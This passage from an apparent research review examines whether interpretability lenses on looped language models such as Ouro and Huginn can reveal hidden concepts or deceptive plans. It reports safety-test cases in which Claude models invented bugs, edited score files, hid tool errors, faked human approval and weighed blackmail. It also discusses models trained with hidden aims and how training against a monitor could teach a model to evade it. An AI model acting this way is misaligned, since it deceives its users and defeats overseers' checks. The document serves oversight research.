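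Wang and Reid ran 192 swaps on Ouro, using countries, months, animals and numbers. In Gurnee and colleagues' version of this test, each prompt names the first concept, as in "the capital of France is". A swap succeeds if the model gives the answer for the other concept. Without a swap, Ouro answered 42 of 64 such prompts correctly, so even a perfect swap would sometimes have failed.

| Iterations with the swap | All 192 | Countries (48) | Months (48) | Animals (48) |
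|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 73 (38%) | 33 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 only | 40 (21%) | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 only | 48 (25%) | 30 | 12 | 6 |

The number swaps never worked. Overall, swaps succeeded most often when they stayed in place through all the remaining iterations. When a swap made only in iteration 2 failed, the new answer's median rank was 7 at the end of that iteration and 44 by the end of iteration 4, while the original answer returned to rank 1. Wang and Reid infer that the later iterations recompute the original concept from the rest of the context.

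The results differ greatly between categories, though. For countries, a swap in iteration 2 alone succeeded 31 times, against 33 for a swap held to the end. Nearly all the difference between the two totals comes from months and animals. Ouro's later iterations therefore don't always undo a change, and they rarely did for countries, which include Italy.

The swaps show that the lens has found directions that affect Ouro's answers. They are less direct evidence about the riddle, where the model has to infer the country. A separate test used 90 prompts with an unspoken intermediate concept. Ouro answered only 43 of them correctly without the swap, and swapping the concept produced the matching answer for 26 of the 90. So the model seems to use some unspoken concepts, although the test doesn't show that each one forms in an earlier iteration than the answer.

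In Huginn, 25 of the 192 swaps (13 per cent) succeeded when the team applied them in the ranges of the last three lenses. Applying them in the last range alone gave the same counts in every category, while applying them in the second-to-last range alone worked 5 times. A swap therefore has about the same short reach as a reading. The success rate is low partly because Huginn is weak at the task even without a swap, answering only 28 of the 64 prompts correctly.

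As a control, Wang and Reid removed a single direction from the state in prompts that the models had answered correctly. When they removed the direction of the concept in the prompt, Ouro kept 30 of 42 correct answers and Huginn kept 17 of 28. When they removed the direction of an unrelated word, both models kept all their correct answers. This shows that removing a direction doesn't always damage the answer. But a state probably contains very little of an unrelated word, so removing that word's direction changes the state less. A stricter control would remove an equally large part of the state in a direction unrelated to the question.

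### Limits of the Jacobian lens

Yan and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the lens's short range. A linear map can't reproduce the nonlinear response of the layers it replaces, and averaging over non-Gaussian states adds more error. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank as the state came closer to the target. A word missing from a reading far from the target may be absent from the state, or the lens may fail to detect it at that distance.

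Like the other lenses, the Jacobian lens can name only concepts that have a single token. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, "photosynthesis" appeared only as the fragment "phot". A list of words also doesn't show how they are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a fact about spiders or from three separate thoughts. Even sums of 50 word vectors accounted for only 21.5 per cent of the variation in Ouro's states and 10.2 per cent in Huginn's. Nanda warns that word-based methods may work less well on models trained extensively in latent reasoning, because their representations could drift from human language.

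The results also depend on how the words in a state are listed and how many directions an edit removes. Wang and Reid listed the words in each state in two ways, by taking the eight highest scores and by finding the best-fitting sum of word vectors. The average overlap between the lists ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 1 would mean identical lists. Removing one concept's direction from iteration 2 of Ouro left all 42 correct answers intact, but removing the ten directions that best described each state left only 6.

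The R-lens calculates the derivatives differently to limit the build-up of errors, and its developers reported cleaner readings in early layers. However, *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, found no improvement over the Jacobian lens in those layers on its task.

Wang and Reid also describe a structural blind spot. The lens measures how a state influences the output, so they argue that it can't show content the model holds but isn't currently using to choose the next token. In one experiment, they gave the models a category and asked them to think of an unnamed member. The expected word was no more readable than unrelated words, with or without this request. They can't tell from the lens whether the models held the concept without using it or never thought of it.

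Their argument is too strong as stated, because the matrix is an average over many other texts and does not change with the prompt. If a model stores an idle concept in the same direction it uses when the concept affects the output, the lens will still show it. Gurnee and colleagues saw this when they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed "orange". Wang and Reid found something similar when they told models to focus on a topic while writing something else. The topic was among the top five words in 77 per cent of trials for Ouro, against 39 per cent in the control condition, and in 28 per cent for Huginn, against 15 per cent. The lens does miss idle content that a model keeps in a separate form and converts only when needed.

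## Whether these readings could expose hidden plans

If a looped model planned to deceive its users without writing the plan down, finding the plan with a lens would be harder than finding the intermediate result 6 when a model computes 2 × 3 + 1. With the sum, researchers know in advance which word to look for and roughly when it should appear, but someone monitoring a deployed model knows neither.

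### What a monitor would have to do

Suppose a looped model manages a company's email and conceals a mistake from its user. A vocabulary readout could reveal this only if it met four requirements:

- It names the relevant concept. "Hiding" would help, but no single token stands for "mention the refund and leave out the fee".
- It does so while the concept is active. The model may settle on concealment while reading the prompt, before the reply begins, and even the Jacobian lens can miss content that the model holds without using it.
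- It raises few false alarms.
- It keeps working if training favours states that the lens can't read.

False alarms add up quickly because each token gives several readings. Ouro gives four per token, one at the end of each loop, so a 500-token reply gives 2,000. If one honest reading in 10,000 sets off the alarm, independently of the others, about 18 per cent of honest replies will set it off at least once. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive and the monitor catches every one, it will still flag about 181 honest replies for each deceptive one.

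The last requirement matters most if developers train against the monitor. If they penalise the model whenever the lens shows "hiding", the model can avoid the penalty by no longer concealing things, or by storing the same content in a direction that the output head doesn't score as "hiding". Both changes reduce the penalty equally, so the absence of "hiding" from the readings after such training is weak evidence of honesty.

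### Screening Ouro's early drafts

Zhu and colleagues propose a safety check that uses Ouro's early iterations. It builds on speculative decoding, a way of speeding up generation in which a cheap predictor drafts several tokens and a better one checks them:

1. An early iteration drafts the next few tokens.
2. A safety filter examines the drafts, or the probabilities behind them.
3. If the filter finds a violation, the system stops or redirects the reply before the user sees any of it.
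4. Otherwise, the last iteration checks the drafts, and the user sees only tokens that pass both checks.

Ouro needs no separate drafting model for this, and its last iteration can reuse the work of the earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues call the early output "a reliable proxy" for the final output, but they only propose the screen and give no results for it.

Their Quora test casts doubt on that assumption, since most labels changed between iterations 2 and 4. They cite these changes as a sign of faithful reasoning, but their justification for the screen relies on iterations agreeing. Both claims can be true of different tokens, because most tokens in a reply settle at the first iteration. But the choice between answering a harmful request and refusing it may be one of the harder cases, where an early draft is least reliable.

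Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro's replies to 330 harmful requests became less harmful as the number of iterations rose. An early draft may therefore contain harmful text that the last iteration would have replaced with a refusal, in which case the filter would raise a false alarm.

Even if the early readings matched the final output perfectly, they would not expose a hidden plan. If the model is about to tell a plausible lie, an accurate early reading would show the same lie. Screening these readings could catch openly harmful text sooner and save some computation, but a filter on the finished reply could catch the same text if the system held the reply until the check finished.

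### Unspoken concepts in ordinary models

The closest evidence that a lens can reveal more than the words a model is about to produce comes from Claude models that don't loop. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, applied the Jacobian lens to records of safety tests.

In one test, an auditing program invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, and the model looked up recent interpretability research. The auditor returned fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. In its reply, the model ignored these results and described research progress it had made up. A reader couldn't tell from the reply alone whether the model had overlooked the results or distrusted them. As the model processed the fabricated text, the lens showed "fake", "injection"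 and "fraud", which suggests distrust.

The team found similar words in tests of Claude Opus 4.6:

| What the model did | Words the lens showed |
|---|---|
| failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one | panic, fake |
| edited a score file instead of improving the system | manipulation, realistic |
| replaced a tool's wrong output without saying so | hiding, secret |
| passed off another AI agent's approval as a human's | fake, fraud, unsafe |

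These readings meet the first two requirements well, because relevant concepts appear in them near the moment of decision. They do less well at avoiding false alarms. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared both when Opus 4.5 distrusted someone else's text and when Opus 4.6 presented a false approval as real. A monitor that searched for these words would flag both cases, and a person would have to work out who was deceiving whom.

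In a blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional". The unmodified model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, so an alarm triggered by "leverage" would probably have flagged runs in which the model behaved well.

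When the team removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model's output called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The concepts therefore affected its behaviour, but in most of the original runs an ordinary monitor could also have found the suspicion in the model's written output.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined models that researchers had trained to have hidden aims. One model exploited known biases in the system that scored its answers and concealed this from users. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were often among the lens's top 25 tokens, even on unrelated questions. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The plain logit lens showed neither word even in the model with the aim. Most published readings of looped models use the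 logit lens or the coda lens, so they might miss a similar aim.

Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick", which were almost absent in a comparison model. But these words were already common after the model was trained on documents about cheating and before it had practised cheating. They may therefore reflect those documents, and do not establish an intention to cheat on the request at hand. The team also cautions that well-practised misbehaviour could bypass the concepts the lens can read.

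### Predicting wrong answers in a looped model

The closest study of a looped model tried to predict mistakes rather than detect deception. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a linear probe on a version of Ouro-2.6B that had undergone further reinforcement learning. The model worked through logic puzzles that ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe used the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of written reasoning to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct. The study included only cases where the model had not yet stated an answer in those tokens.

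Kirin scored the probe by AUROC, the measure Zhu and colleagues used for their Quora probes. AUROC is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. The probe reached 0.758, while the probabilities the model gave its own tokens, a simple measure of confidence, reached only 0.515.

An AUROC of 0.758 is far too low for an alarm. If the probe's scores for correct and incorrect answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of correct answers would catch only about 9 per cent of incorrect ones.

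Much of the signal was also in the visible text. A language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens roughly matched the probe, scoring 0.770. But this text reader fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each reply by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, while the probe stayed at 0.777. On a second set of puzzles, Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which rules out question difficulty as an explanation. The probe rated the correct answer higher in 74 per cent of comparisons, and the text reader in 72 per cent. The probe did well mainly where the incorrect answer came sooner, so it may have detected early answers rather than incorrect ones.

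Across different questions, difficulty explains much of the result. On the second set, token confidence combined with simple facts about the puzzle, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, gave an AUROC of 0.681, while the hidden states alone gave 0.683. The study therefore shows that a looped model's states contain information about how its reasoning will end, but it doesn't show that they reveal much a careful reader of the text would miss.

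In a second experiment, Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers, where chance was 28 per cent. At layer 8, the probe succeeded 40 per cent of the time in iteration 1, 56 per cent in iteration 2 and 63 per cent in iteration 3. If signs of trouble develop in the same way, the proposed screen of early drafts would have the weakest evidence if it read only the first iteration.

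### Why a probe may find more than a lens

A vocabulary lens compares a state with directions that stand for tokens, but no token means "this reasoning will end in a wrong answer". A probe learns its own direction from labelled examples. If the toy model's hidden state had a third number that the output head multiplied by zero for every token, changing that number would not affect the logit lens reading, but a probe could base its whole prediction on it.

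Kirin's probe also used far more information than a single reading provides. It combined 24,576 numbers from three layers and four iterations, averaged over the tokens, so it could detect a faint pattern spread across a passage.

The probe's disadvantage is that it needs labelled examples. Logic puzzle answers are easy to check, but to label examples of deception, researchers must already know when the model is deceiving them. They can create such examples artificially, but a probe trained on them may not recognise deception that arises in another way. A probe also produces only a score, which doesn't reveal what the plan is, and Kirin warns that a model trained against a probe can learn to fool it.

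### What remains untested

No published study seems to have tested a vocabulary lens on deception or concealed goals in a looped model. The study closest in subject is by Olszowiec and colleagues, who ran five tests on eight looped models and included harmful requests among their prompts. They measured how the models' states and predictions changed, and whether random noise made the models comply with these requests. Noise that left the answers intelligible did so in at most 4 per cent of cases. None of the tests gave a model something to hide. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, lists auditing and looped transformers as separate applications of the Jacobian lens.

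Researchers could train Ouro to exploit a scoring system's biases, as in the Claude experiment, and check whether "reward" and "bias" become readable at any iteration. They could then run the same test on an ordinary model with the same hidden aim and about as many layers as Ouro applies across all its iterations, to see whether looping makes detection easier or harder.

It is also unclear whether any frontier model in public use is looped. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* relied on an anonymous source. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, treats the looping as fact and reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited it to keep the model's reasoning legible. Hashim notes that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the looping. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely, but points out that Pachocki's statement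 about depth would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

The evidence that Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a looped model is weaker. Çelebi (2026) describes an outside developer's attempt to reconstruct it as one, when Anthropic had published no technical paper on its design. The confirmed looped models, such as Nanbeige4.2-3B, are smaller and open.

### Does looping help or hinder oversight?

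Zhu and colleagues see a safety advantage in being able to read the model's prediction at the end of each loop, because this shows the series of predictions leading to the final one. In *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, the author guesses that a 32-layer model run twice is slightly easier to monitor than a 64-layer model run once, because sharing weights restricts what the model can compute.

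Raschka claims only that looping does not by itself suppress written reasoning. A looped model may write fewer intermediate steps, but so may a larger ordinary model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80 per cent more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance. Raschka also reports that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) found Astra's written reasoning somewhat harder to monitor than Sol's, mostly where it was shorter and less informative. This doesn't show that looping was the cause.

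Critics object to losing text that investigators already rely on. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct how OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Constantin (2026) adds in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report reductions in visible reasoning.

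The two sides disagree partly because they compare looped models with different alternatives. A looped model has no more layers of hidden computation than an ordinary model of the same unrolled depth, and per-loop supervision gives researchers extra points at which to read it. But a looped model can carry out internally steps that a shallower model would have to write down, so researchers may have to rely on lens readings instead of text. Those readings have not yet revealed a concealed aim in any looped model.

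Much then depends on how many iterations developers use. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in the LessWrong post, worries that developers could release a model with a low number and easily raise it later. The post's author doubts that twice GPT-4's depth would let a model devise a robust way to fake the records of its tool use, but thinks that 10 or 20 times that depth might. Geoffrey Irving, who consulted experts in circuit complexity, is less reassured by limits on depth, arguing that a limit has to be very low to rule much out and that one in the hundreds offers no real protection.

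Results from released models suggest that adding iterations may soon stop helping without further training. Ouro gets worse at many tasks beyond the four iterations it was trained with, and Huginn's scores on GSM8K barely improve after 16. Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters, uses only two iterations. But nobody has published a test of many iterations in a frontier-scale model, where the gains could be different.
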